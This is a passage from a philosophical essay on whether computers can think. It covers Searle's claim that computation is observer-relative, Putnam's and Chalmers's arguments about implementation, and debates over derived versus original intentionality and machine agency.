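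If "machine" means a device that someone made, premise 2 has to apply even to an artificial brain that matches yours cell for cell. Searle thought such a brain could think. A defender of premise 2 has to explain why being made would prevent it from thinking.

Searle's arguments about digital computers support at most the claim that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Premise 2 adds that nothing else about any computer could give it understanding, including its materials, history and connections with the world. Searle didn't claim to know that, and he left open whether silicon chips could think.

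## Whether computation exists only relative to an observer

In 1980, Searle took it for granted that computers run programs, but ten years later he decided that he had been wrong to take this for granted. In a lecture reprinted almost unchanged in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that nothing is a computer in its own right, because a thing computes only relative to someone who treats it as computing.

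The new argument has a different target from the Chinese room. Someone can accept that a program isn't enough for a mind and still think that the brain is a digital computer, working on symbols much as a laptop does. Searle called this view cognitivism and asked what kind of fact about a brain could make it true. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't answer this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the theory deals with computation in the abstract, and that how it relates to physical things needs further investigation.

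### Syntax and physics

Turing defined computation with an imaginary machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s. A laptop has voltages that people have agreed to count as 0s and 1s, and they could have used cogs, water or trained pigeons instead. Functionalists see nothing odd in this, since carburetors can also be made of brass or steel. Searle replied that a carburetor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, whereas a computer only needs parts that we can label as 0s and 1s.

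His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols according to their syntax.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property. A thing is a symbol only relative to someone who uses or interprets it as one.
3. Therefore nothing computes except relative to someone who interprets it.

Searle concluded that "the brain is a digital computer" isn't even false, because it has no clear sense. He granted that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched the steps of a text editor. He compared this to finding a rock shaped like a chair, which doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one.

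If he is right, anyone who thinks that having a mind consists in computing faces a regress. My brain would compute only if some mind interpreted it. That mind would also consist in computing, so it would need an interpreter too, and so on. My own mind couldn't be the interpreter, because it would have to exist before it could interpret anything. At least one mind must therefore consist in something other than computing. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), Lerchner drew a similar conclusion in 2026, that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't constitute it.

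Dennett had already suggested a way to do without an interpreter in the head. To explain how a machine multiplies six by eight, we first imagine an agent inside it who can multiply. We then replace him with stupider agents who can only add, and those with agents who can only change a 0 to a 1. A simple switch can do that last job, so no agents remain. Searle objected that even the bottom step needs someone to treat the switch's positions as 0 and 1. This seems half right, because the switch doesn't need an interpreter to flip but may need one for the flip to be a 0 becoming a 1.

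### One gate, two functions

An electronic gate shows what an interpreter adds. Sprevak uses the example in a 2010 paper, and Dewhurst discusses it in *Rejecting the Received View*. The gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The first three columns of the table describe what the gate does, and the last two describe the same behaviour under opposite labellings.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | If 0 V is 1 and 5 V is 0 |
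|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Under the first labelling, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. Under the second, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. The gate's physical behavior is the same under both labellings but the rule differs, whereas in the pq-system only the meanings of the symbols varied.

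The choice of labels has limits. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so it gives each output in two of the four rows. Our gate gives one output in three rows and the other output in one. No consistent labelling of its voltages can change that, so nobody can make it an exclusive-or gate by deciding to see it as one. If we swap the labels throughout a large circuit, every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa, but gates that worked differently before still work differently.

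*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses the same example to argue that computational structure can't be the basis of consciousness, because that structure exists only as meaning for an observer. This doesn't follow, because although the labels depend on an observer, the way each output depends on the inputs does not, and a computationalist can say that minds arise from that dependence. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* takes this approach. It grants that symbols assigned from outside are observer-relative and looks for structure that isn't. A computationalist who does this has to stop saying that a gate is really an AND gate, but that seems a minor concession.

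### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

Her answer would be useless if everything had every structure. Searle thought that the usual definition of computation had this result. On that definition, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

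Searle didn't describe how to find the pattern. Hilary Putnam had given a detailed construction in 1988, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out and criticizes. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state comes next. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and simply alternates between them. He argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements it between 12:00 and 12:07:

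1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals of one minute each.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps affecting it.
3. Let s1 cover all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 those in the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 2, none of these overlap.
4. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
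5. Count *a* as A and *b* as B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton requires.

To get a different automaton, we would group the seven states differently. So if implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that *a* and *b* are just odd collections rather than real states of the rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

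### Chalmers's answer

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock *did* go from *a* to *b*, whereas a real implementation *would* go from *a* to *b* however it got into *a*. The table for the electronic gate likewise describes what the gate would do with two inputs of 5 volts, even if nobody ever supplies them.

The rock fails this test in two ways. First, if the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone from *a* into some state that Putnam never mapped to anything. Second, an automaton usually has rules for states that don't come up on a particular run. If the rules include "C leads to D", something about the rock has to make it true that it would have gone from C to D, and nothing in Putnam's construction does.

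Chalmers then repairs the construction. He supposes that the rock contains a "clock", a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each unused setting of the dial supplies another series of states, which we can match to the parts of the automaton that its actual run didn't reach. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton of this simple kind, and Chalmers thinks most objects have both.

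He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They take no input, so each can only go through a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy. A person, by contrast, would have acted differently if asked a different question.

Adding inputs to the definition of implementation helps, but doesn't make it strict enough. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. They respond identically, though the second does far more. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of all its inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the second machine's computation. This would be a problem for functionalists, because their view would be almost the same as behaviorism.

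So Chalmers uses a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial state automaton*. Its total state consists of the states of many parts, and its rules specify how each part's next state depends on the others. To implement one, an object needs a separate physical region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of states the parts could be in. A brain plausibly implements a very complex automaton like this, since changing one neuron would affect others.

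Relabelling a rock's states can't make it meet this requirement. Without the proper connections, each part would have to store a record of what every part was doing a moment earlier to get every combination right. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step. After a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times their original length, and the object would soon be larger than the known universe.

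On this account, the wall almost certainly isn't running WordStar. Searle partly anticipated this answer. He thought a better definition of computation, one that mentioned causes, could probably avoid making everything a computer, but he said the deeper problem was that syntax is observer-relative. The gate passes Chalmers's test under both labellings, which may seem to support Searle, but Chalmers can reply that the gate implements both AND and OR, that each is an objective fact about it, and that an observer only chooses which fact to mention.

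### What the answer leaves open

Under Chalmers's definition, the impossibly large object still counts as an implementation. He thinks it shouldn't, and admits that the definition needs another condition, which he can't yet state. This matters mainly for the strict version of strong AI, which has to hold for every possible object. He also suspects that requiring a separate region for each part is too strict, because an ordinary computer moves data around its memory as space becomes free.

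Recent work on neural networks has revived the worry that implementation is too easy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under some minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if we allow any translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. The paper's own account of implementation already includes causes and counterfactuals, so those alone don't prevent the result. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions rules out many translations, but he thinks it too strict. The result is also a reason to care that very simple probes could read the board from the Othello network, since a complicated enough translation might have found a board in any system.

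A different problem is that one object can implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two advanced enough AI programs might have two minds. Shagrir thinks cases of simultaneous implementation undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind.

The hardest problem concerns the counterfactuals themselves. Suppose a conscious machine contains a wire that carries no signal all afternoon. Cutting the wire at noon changes nothing that the machine does before evening. But it changes what the machine *would* have done in some other circumstances, so the machine may no longer implement the same automaton. It is hard to believe that its experience changed at noon because of a wire it wasn't using. Maudlin raised this difficulty in 1989, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still lists it as open, on the grounds that computation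 is "counterfactually loaded, while consciousness seems not to be". Chalmers can't drop the counterfactuals, because he needs them to exclude the rock.

This is less of a problem for understanding than for consciousness. Someone who understands "John ordered lobster" could tell you whether John ordered food, even if you never ask. If we cut the connection that would have let a machine answer, it seems natural to say that the machine now understands a little less.

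### Do chosen descriptions explain anything?

Searle also argued that the 0s and 1s in a computer can't cause anything, because they exist only "in the eyes of the beholder", and that the circuits do all the causing. We could describe a nail as calculating how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but this wouldn't help anyone understand hammering. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott 1996) argues that Searle's point about causation relies on the claim that syntax is observer-relative, so it is not an independent argument.

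Endicott also complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three ways. Sometimes it means determined by lower-level physical facts, sometimes it means definable in physical terms, and usually it means real rather than "as if". A property can be real even if we can't define it in physical terms. "Pump" isn't a term of physics, yet Searle says that hearts intrinsically pump blood. So even if we couldn't define "symbol" in physical terms, it wouldn't follow that symbols exist only for observers.

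White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, accepts that computational explanations depend on a particular choice of concepts, but says the same is true of much of science. Physicists explain why an ice cube melts using quantities such as entropy and temperature, which they chose from the countless ways of grouping arrangements of molecules. The explanation fails with a badly chosen grouping, but the ice melts whether or not anyone has chosen one. White thinks Searle noticed a real dependence on concepts and mistook it for a dependence on observers.

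White's best example is DNA. Cells build proteins by reading DNA in groups of three bases, with each group standing for an amino acid. The pairing of groups with acids is somewhat arbitrary, like the labels on the gate, but no person assigned it, and biologists had to discover it. Searle could answer that "reading" and "standing for" are our words for what is just chemistry. Even so, the division into threes is part of how the cell works, and a description that left it out would miss part of why the cell makes the proteins it does.

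The same test can distinguish brains from nails. A nail has no separate parts whose states correspond to the force of the hammer and the density of the wood and then combine to determine how far it goes in. The visual system might have parts whose states correspond to edges and shadows in this way, and neuroscientists can look for them. If they find some, saying that those parts compute would be more informative than saying that a nail does.

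### Computers as things that people set up

The philosopher John Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, defends a more careful version of Searle's claim. (Beth Preston, who named the ontological argument, is a different philosopher.) He objects to the phrase "observer-relative" because watching a laptop doesn't affect whether it computes. In his view, a laptop computes because its designers assigned 0 and 1 to two kinds of electronic state. They had to choose from a limited range of options, and it didn't matter which they chose. Once they had chosen, it was an objective fact that the device was a computer.

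Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency has an objective answer, but the answer depends on what someone at a central bank once did. The same design of note could be worth one dollar in one country and five pounds in another, just as the gate can be AND in one factory's product and OR in another's. He thinks nothing in physics, chemistry or biology works like this, so he agrees with Searle that computing is not an intrinsic property of machines. Preston says that if scientists decide that brains compute, they will have extended the concept of computing, though he thinks they may have good reason to.

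This seems right about what we ordinarily call computers, but it weakens the regress. If only things that somebody has labelled can compute, then brains don't compute, and minds don't consist in computing in that sense. But computationalists about the brain mean that it has a certain causal organization. This is computing in Preston's extended sense, which doesn't require an earlier mind. If a lightning strike happened to assemble a perfect copy of a laptop, Preston would have to say that the copy isn't a computer, although it would do everything a laptop does. If minds depend on what a system's parts do to each other, the copy's lack of a designer is irrelevant.

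Mechanistic accounts of computation include the extended sense in the definition. In *Physical Computation*, Piccinini (2018) argues that a system can compute without representing anything. Dewhurst explains that, on this account, a computing system consists of digits and processors. Two physical states count as the same digit if the processors treat them the same way, so the machine's own workings determine what its digits are. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini also claims that his account doesn't imply that everything is a computer.

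Dewhurst accepts that the gate computes neither AND nor OR until somebody labels its voltages. But he says we don't need the labels to know which computation it performs. We can say that it produces 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, he concludes that two machines with identical insides perform the same computation even if one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market, because only our use of them differs.

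A description in volts raises a problem, though, because computation is supposed to be possible in any material. Suppose one gate releases a marble only if marbles arrive at both inputs, and another releases a marble if one arrives at either. If a marble corresponds to 5 volts, the first performs the same computation as the electronic gate. If it corresponds to 0 volts, the second does. Since the structure is the same in both cases, Dewhurst should probably say that both gates perform the same computation as the electronic one. An engineer would find that strange, but it doesn't threaten computationalism, which requires only the structure.

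Dewhurst's answer also means that something other than the computation itself must determine what it is about, as Searle had always said of programs.

### What becomes of the Chinese room

Endicott points out that Searle treated syntax as a real property of computers in the Chinese room argument. Searle later denied this, so his two arguments seem to conflict. If things run programs only relative to an observer, it is unclear what the Chinese room argument was about. Searle also cannot consistently say both that strong AI is false and that it is too unclear to be false.

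The man in the room is not the difficulty. Searle says that someone who consciously follows rules really is following them, and that no outside interpreter is needed. It is the computer that, on his later view, "is not literally following any rules at all". In The New York Review of Books, he called the later point "a natural extension" of the earlier one. The two arguments do fit together if we put them like this:

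1. A physical system runs a program either as a fact independent of observers or only relative to someone who interprets it.
2. If it is an independent fact, running the program is still not enough for understanding, as the Chinese room shows.
3. If it is only relative to an interpreter, running the program is not enough for understanding, because nobody can make a machine understand by relabelling its voltages.
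4. Therefore, either way, running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle can assert this without contradicting himself. He would be assuming in premise 2 what his opponents believe, and arguing that it doesn't help them. Premise 3 also seems true. But the later argument doesn't support premise 2, which still faces the systems reply and every other objection to the Chinese room. Premise 2 may even be harder to defend than before. If running a program is a fact independent of any observer, the most likely reason is that Chalmers is right and it consists in having a certain causal organization. The premise that programs are purely formal doesn't rule out that some such organization is enough for understanding.

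Premise 3 also weakens the Chinese room argument. In 1980, Searle argued that Schank's computer understood nothing because it had nothing that he lacked in the room. But if running a program is only a matter of interpretation, he and the computer share only a description that people apply to both. His failure to understand Chinese is then poor evidence about the computer, which has circuits where he has a rule book and a pencil. To show that the computer doesn't understand, he would have to say something about what those circuits can and can't cause.

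## Whether a made thing can have only borrowed meaning

A printed encyclopedia contains information about volcanoes only because people wrote it for other people to read. If someone loads the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a user might feel that she is talking to someone who knows about volcanoes. But the computer's symbols seem to be about volcanoes for the same reason the ink was. Their intentionality is derived, whereas your own thought about a volcano seems to have original intentionality. This contrast suggests an argument against thinking machines that doesn't depend on the Chinese room:

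1. A machine's states get their meaning from its designers or users.
2. Meaning that began in somebody else's purposes can never become the machine's own.
3. A person's thoughts mean something in their own right.
4. Therefore no machine's states have meaning in the way a person's thoughts do.

People who use the argument usually leave premise 2 unstated. Without it, premise 1 shows only where a machine's meaning comes from, not that the machine can never have any of its own. According to *Artefacts*, a textbook discussion of the argument, supporters hold that even if computers had designed and built each other for many generations, their symbols would still have only borrowed meaning, because people made the first computers.

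*Artefacts* also offers the counterexample of a human being whom biochemists synthesize from the same kind of cells as ours. She would presumably have pains, beliefs and desires like anyone else. Searle has to agree, since he thought an artificial brain sufficiently like ours could think. Being made is therefore not enough to rule out original intentionality.

Guide dogs are also a problem for premise 2. A trainer teaches a dog to stop at the edge of the pavement, and the purpose is entirely the trainer's, but the dog notices the edge. A defender can reply that the dog had a mind before anyone trained it. The defender then has to claim that a thing that starts with no meaning of its own can't acquire any from what others do to it, which is much less obvious than the remark about encyclopedias.

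*Artefacts* still doubts that an ordinary computer has much intentionality, because its goals are so limited. If a medical program asks about a patient's temperature and the user asks why, it can name the hypothesis it is testing and perhaps a higher goal, but its reasons soon end with producing the answer the user requested. A doctor's reasons might end with wanting to relieve suffering. This difference is real, but it concerns their goals rather than who made them.

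### The coin tester in Panama

Dennett rejects premise 3. His 1987 argument begins with an American soft-drink machine with a coin-testing device. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state he calls Q and accepts the coin. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into Q, and we count these as mistakes. But physics explains the response to a slug just as well as the response to a quarter. Only the purposes of the people who build and use the device make it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

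Now someone ships the device to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have different designs stamped on them, but they match American quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device goes into the same physical state in every case in this table:

| What someone inserts | In the United States | In Panama |
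|---|---|---|
| American quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

(Panama in fact accepts American money too, so the example needs a drinks company that wants only balboas.)

Nothing inside the device has changed, so what Q means must depend partly on something outside it. Dennett says it depends on what somebody chose the device for. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the device because it detects quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one, even after ten years of accepting American quarters. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people notice that the device is useful. Dennett doesn't think there is any deeper fact about what Q means.

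Searle and Fodor could accept all of this. Fodor told Dennett that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Both philosophers disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people. Suppose Jones wakes up on a planet with no horses, looks out of the window and sees a "schmorse", an animal that only a trained biologist could tell from a horse. Most people feel there must be a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about the coin tester.

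In his more persuasive example, a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. It is hard to see what could settle whether they are wrong. But even if nothing does, this shows only that their meaning is indefinite, not that it is borrowed. Someone could accept that the meaning of human thoughts is sometimes indefinite and still say that it is original.

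### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett uses a different story to show that human meaning is derived. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Nobody can look after the capsule for that long, so you put it inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. You can't give the robot instructions while you sleep, so it has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots for fuel or decide when to cooperate with them. It will need to monitor its own states, and it could tell a visitor what it was doing and why. Over four centuries it might take on projects you never imagined, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

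According to the argument from making, the robot only behaves *as if* it plans and decides, because you built it to serve your purposes. But Richard Dawkins had described human beings in much the same way in 1976, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If a design process produced something to serve the interests of something else, its intentionality is derived.
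2. Natural selection produced human beings to preserve their genes.
3. Therefore human intentionality is derived.

If this is right, no person or machine has original intentionality in Searle's sense. Dennett says that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection, which doesn't represent anything. He compares a shopping list in your head with one on paper. Both mean what they do because of their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

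Dennett thinks human intentionality is both real and derived, so we can't conclude that a machine doesn't understand just because its intentionality is derived. He doesn't claim that a coin tester understands money.

### Did natural selection mean anything by us?

On Searle's view, a map has derived intentionality because a mapmaker meant something by it. Natural selection has no intentions, so our thoughts can't derive their meaning from it. Saying that it "wants" something is only as-if talk, like saying that water wants to run downhill. Evolution produced brains, which cause thoughts that are about things in their own right.

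Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight, but points out that it favors traits for some of their effects and not others. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because of their rhythm. He also discusses an enzyme which, according to a biochemistry textbook, "corrects its own errors" and lets through only about one in 3,000. The enzyme has no concept of an error, but it exists because enzymes like it removed errors. Dennett concludes that there are reasons for such traits, and that selection "recognized" those reasons without representing them.

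That is a good argument that organs have functions, but it doesn't show that natural selection means anything. Searle therefore seems right that "derived" is a misleading word for what evolution gave us. But his reply makes premise 2 harder to defend. If a process with no purposes can produce creatures whose thoughts are their own, it is unclear why an engineer's purposes should stop her from doing the same. Searle would say that the problem with computers is that they rely on programs, not that they have designers. But that answer depends on the Chinese room argument, and the argument from making adds nothing to it.

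Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, also denies that evolution gave us our intentionality in the way a programmer gives a computer its intentionality. He points out that his shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would call its color "derived" from his not spilling the coffee. Similarly, natural selection could help to explain our intentionality without making it derived.

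Dennett's argument also requires that natural selection help to explain our traits, and Nanay points out that some philosophers deny this. Elliott Sober, for example, imagines an animal with two offspring, only one of which has a useful mutation. The one without it dies, and the other has a daughter with the same mutation. The daughter has it because it occurred in her mother and she inherited it. The death of her mother's sibling made no difference. On this view, selection eliminates animals but doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits.

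Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. An eye, for instance, requires many successive mutations. Once selection had made animals with the earlier mutations common, the later ones were much more likely to occur in an animal that already had the earlier ones. Nanay has himself defended the view that cumulative selection can explain traits, so he objects only that Dennett relies on a disputed claim.

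Nanay's other objection is about types. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed corkscrews to open bottles. By analogy, my heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favored my ancestors' hearts for pumping blood, but this requires that my heart be the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to establish that:

- **By function.** This is circular, because function is what we were trying to explain.
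- **By shape.** A malformed heart is still a heart, and a fish's heart is built quite differently from ours.
- **By descent.** An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share a line of descent, but one is a wing and the other is a leg.

Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, he argues. We count an eagle's eyes and those of its amphibian ancestor as the same type, however long ago the amphibian lived, because selection kept favoring eyes for the same function. So we can't say which ancestors are recent enough without appealing to function again.

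I don't think this circle is a serious problem. We can say that my heart is for pumping because it descends from hearts that selection favored for pumping. That is a claim about my ancestors' history, and we can make it without first classifying my heart by its function. Even if Nanay is right, he has only removed one way of defending the claim that computers can think. He says himself that he hasn't shown they can't.

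### Millikan on history and content

Ruth Millikan bases a theory of meaning on this sort of history. She defines a thing's *proper function* as, roughly, the effect that explains why earlier things of its kind were copied. It depends on the thing's history, not on what the thing can do now or what things of its kind usually do. For example, the proper function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, even though most sperm never do.

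For Millikan, a representation comes between a producer and a consumer that have evolved together. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. Each call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. Looking up helps when there is an eagle, so the call that prompts it means an eagle, and a monkey that gives this call for a falling leaf has made a mistake.

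The call gets its content from how listeners use it, not from what usually causes it. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan, gives the example of very cautious warning signals, which animals produce even when there is no danger. Even if most alarms are false, the call can still mean danger, because responding to it paid off only when the danger was real. This explains how a state, unlike the coin tester's, can misrepresent without anyone to interpret it.

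New devices have no history to give them a function, so Millikan explains their functions as what she calls *derived* proper functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* illustrates the idea with a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever turned before. The shade has no history, but the mechanism that produced it does, and that mechanism is for hiding chameleons, so the new brown is for hiding this one. Human intentions work similarly. If you set out to make a can opener, the result is for opening cans, even if its design is completely new and it doesn't work. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver can also inherit the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention.

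Most human thoughts are in the same position as the new shade of brown. None of our distant ancestors survived by thinking about can openers, so on Millikan's theory a thought about one must get its function from more general mechanisms that do have a history. A machine's states could be derived in this sense and still be as meaningful as many of our thoughts, even though calling them derived may sound like the argument from making in biological language.

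The person whom biochemists synthesized has no ancestors. The theory therefore implies that, unless copying the human design gives her a share in our history, her first apparent thoughts about breakfast are not about breakfast. Most people will find this harder to believe than any claim in the argument from making.

### Could learning supply a history?

Learning also keeps some internal states and discards others because of what they do. Fred Dretske, who agreed with Searle about the computers of his day, told Dennett that engineers could in principle build a machine that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. At first, the machine's states would have only the functions the engineers assigned to them. But as it learned from its surroundings, its states could gain functions that nobody had assigned.

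Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state has no fixed meaning and so can't be mistaken, and the time afterwards. This doesn't seem to defeat Dretske's account, since there is no exact moment at which a child has learned the word "dog" either. Dennett objected that if learning can give states a meaning within one lifetime, natural selection can do so over millions of years. That challenges Dretske's denial that we could be born with any concepts, but not his claim about machines that learn.

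Training a neural network is a process of this general kind, and some philosophers have used it to argue that language models can refer to things. But it is unclear whose purposes the training serves. If the owner of the coin tester checked its takings every evening and marked the slugs, and its circuits adjusted to reject coins like them, after a year it might detect balboas by a method nobody designed. The owner's marks would still determine what counts as success. If he began marking worn coins as slugs, the device would learn to reject them.

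The survival robot could learn without anybody marking its mistakes. If it adjusts its search for fuel according to whether its tank fills up, a state that leads it to fuel will persist for that reason. The designer gave the robot its tendency to keep itself going, but natural selection gave animals much the same tendency. So the robot has a better claim than the coin tester to meanings of its own, while a model that learns from people's ratings is more like the coin tester.

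Whether this difference matters depends on the theory of meaning. For Millikan, a state needs the right history of use to have meaning, and that history can include selection by people. Someone who thinks meaning requires purposes of one's own, such as a wish to relieve suffering, will require more than a history of training, and perhaps more than the robot has.

### Is a machine's agency borrowed too?

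There is a parallel argument about action. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, discusses the claim that what a robot does is only an extension of what its designer does. He takes his main argument from a 1981 paper by Lynne Rudder Baker:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as "I".
3. Machines can't have that perspective.
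4. Therefore machines can't be agents.

Thinking of yourself as "I" differs from thinking of someone who happens to be you. Oedipus could demand a search for Laius's killer without realizing that he was the killer. Baker argued that no amount of third-person information about someone adds up to the thought "that's me", and that programmers can give a machine only third-person information.

Berkich questions premise 2 because a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a saber-toothed tiger would lose valuable seconds. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts intentionally if she wants a result, believes her action will bring it about, and acts because of both. The action must also come about in the right way. A man who boards a plane to London, Ontario, thinking it is going to England, doesn't fly to England intentionally if a hijacker happens to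 divert it there. None of these conditions contains the word "I". Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason about where it buried a bone without any concept of itself.

Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. Baker treats every machine like a toy car that steers by a notched disk, where whoever cuts the notches decides the route. But engineers can build a car that detects obstacles and cuts its own notches, or one that tries many disks and copies those that work. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes.

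The rovers show that a machine can do things its designer did not anticipate. They are less convincing as examples of intention, because Davidson's account requires a desire as well as a belief. A rover has something like a belief about which slope is too steep, but it is hard to find anything in it like a desire to reach the far side of the crater. Being sent by someone else does not rule out intention, since an employee whose boss sends her to Leeds still goes there intentionally. Berkich accepts that the rovers' intentions are extremely crude, and that someone still has to show that computation can produce attitudes such as wanting and believing.

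### Plates, grapes and failed inventions

The argument from making assumes that a maker's purposes work quite differently from the processes that shape living things. Beth Preston's work after her 1995 paper challenges that assumption. In a 1998 article summarized on PhilPeople, she argued that we need two notions of function for both organisms and artifacts: proper function, which depends on a history of copying, and system function, which depends on what a thing currently does as part of something larger. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also have the system function of catching water under a potted plant.

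In *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), Preston also denies that makers' intentions are the ultimate source of these functions. People form the intention to make a plate because they grew up in a society that has plates, and using plates passes on both the object and the intention. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first.

Preston noted that domestication makes it hard to separate made things from natural ones. Dan Sperber gives the example of seedless grapes, which look like pure artifacts because they can't reproduce by seed. The fruit still serves its biological function of getting animals to eat it and spread the plant, because people who like the grapes grow more vines from cuttings.

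All this is about function, and a plate has a function without having thoughts, so Preston's work gives us no reason to think that a machine means anything. But it does undermine the idea that a designer is an independent source of purpose and can only lend that purpose to what she makes.

But new inventions are a problem for Preston. An early flying machine that crashed on its first trial was obviously for flying. Since neither it nor any earlier machine could fly, its function seems to have come entirely from its inventor's intention. Evolution has nothing quite like this, because a wing can't be for flying until an ancestor's wing has helped that ancestor fly. But if later inventors improved the machine, and people kept copying it because it flew, the copies would have a proper function for the same sort of reason that a bird's wing does. They would still have it after everyone had forgotten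 the first inventor and what he wanted.
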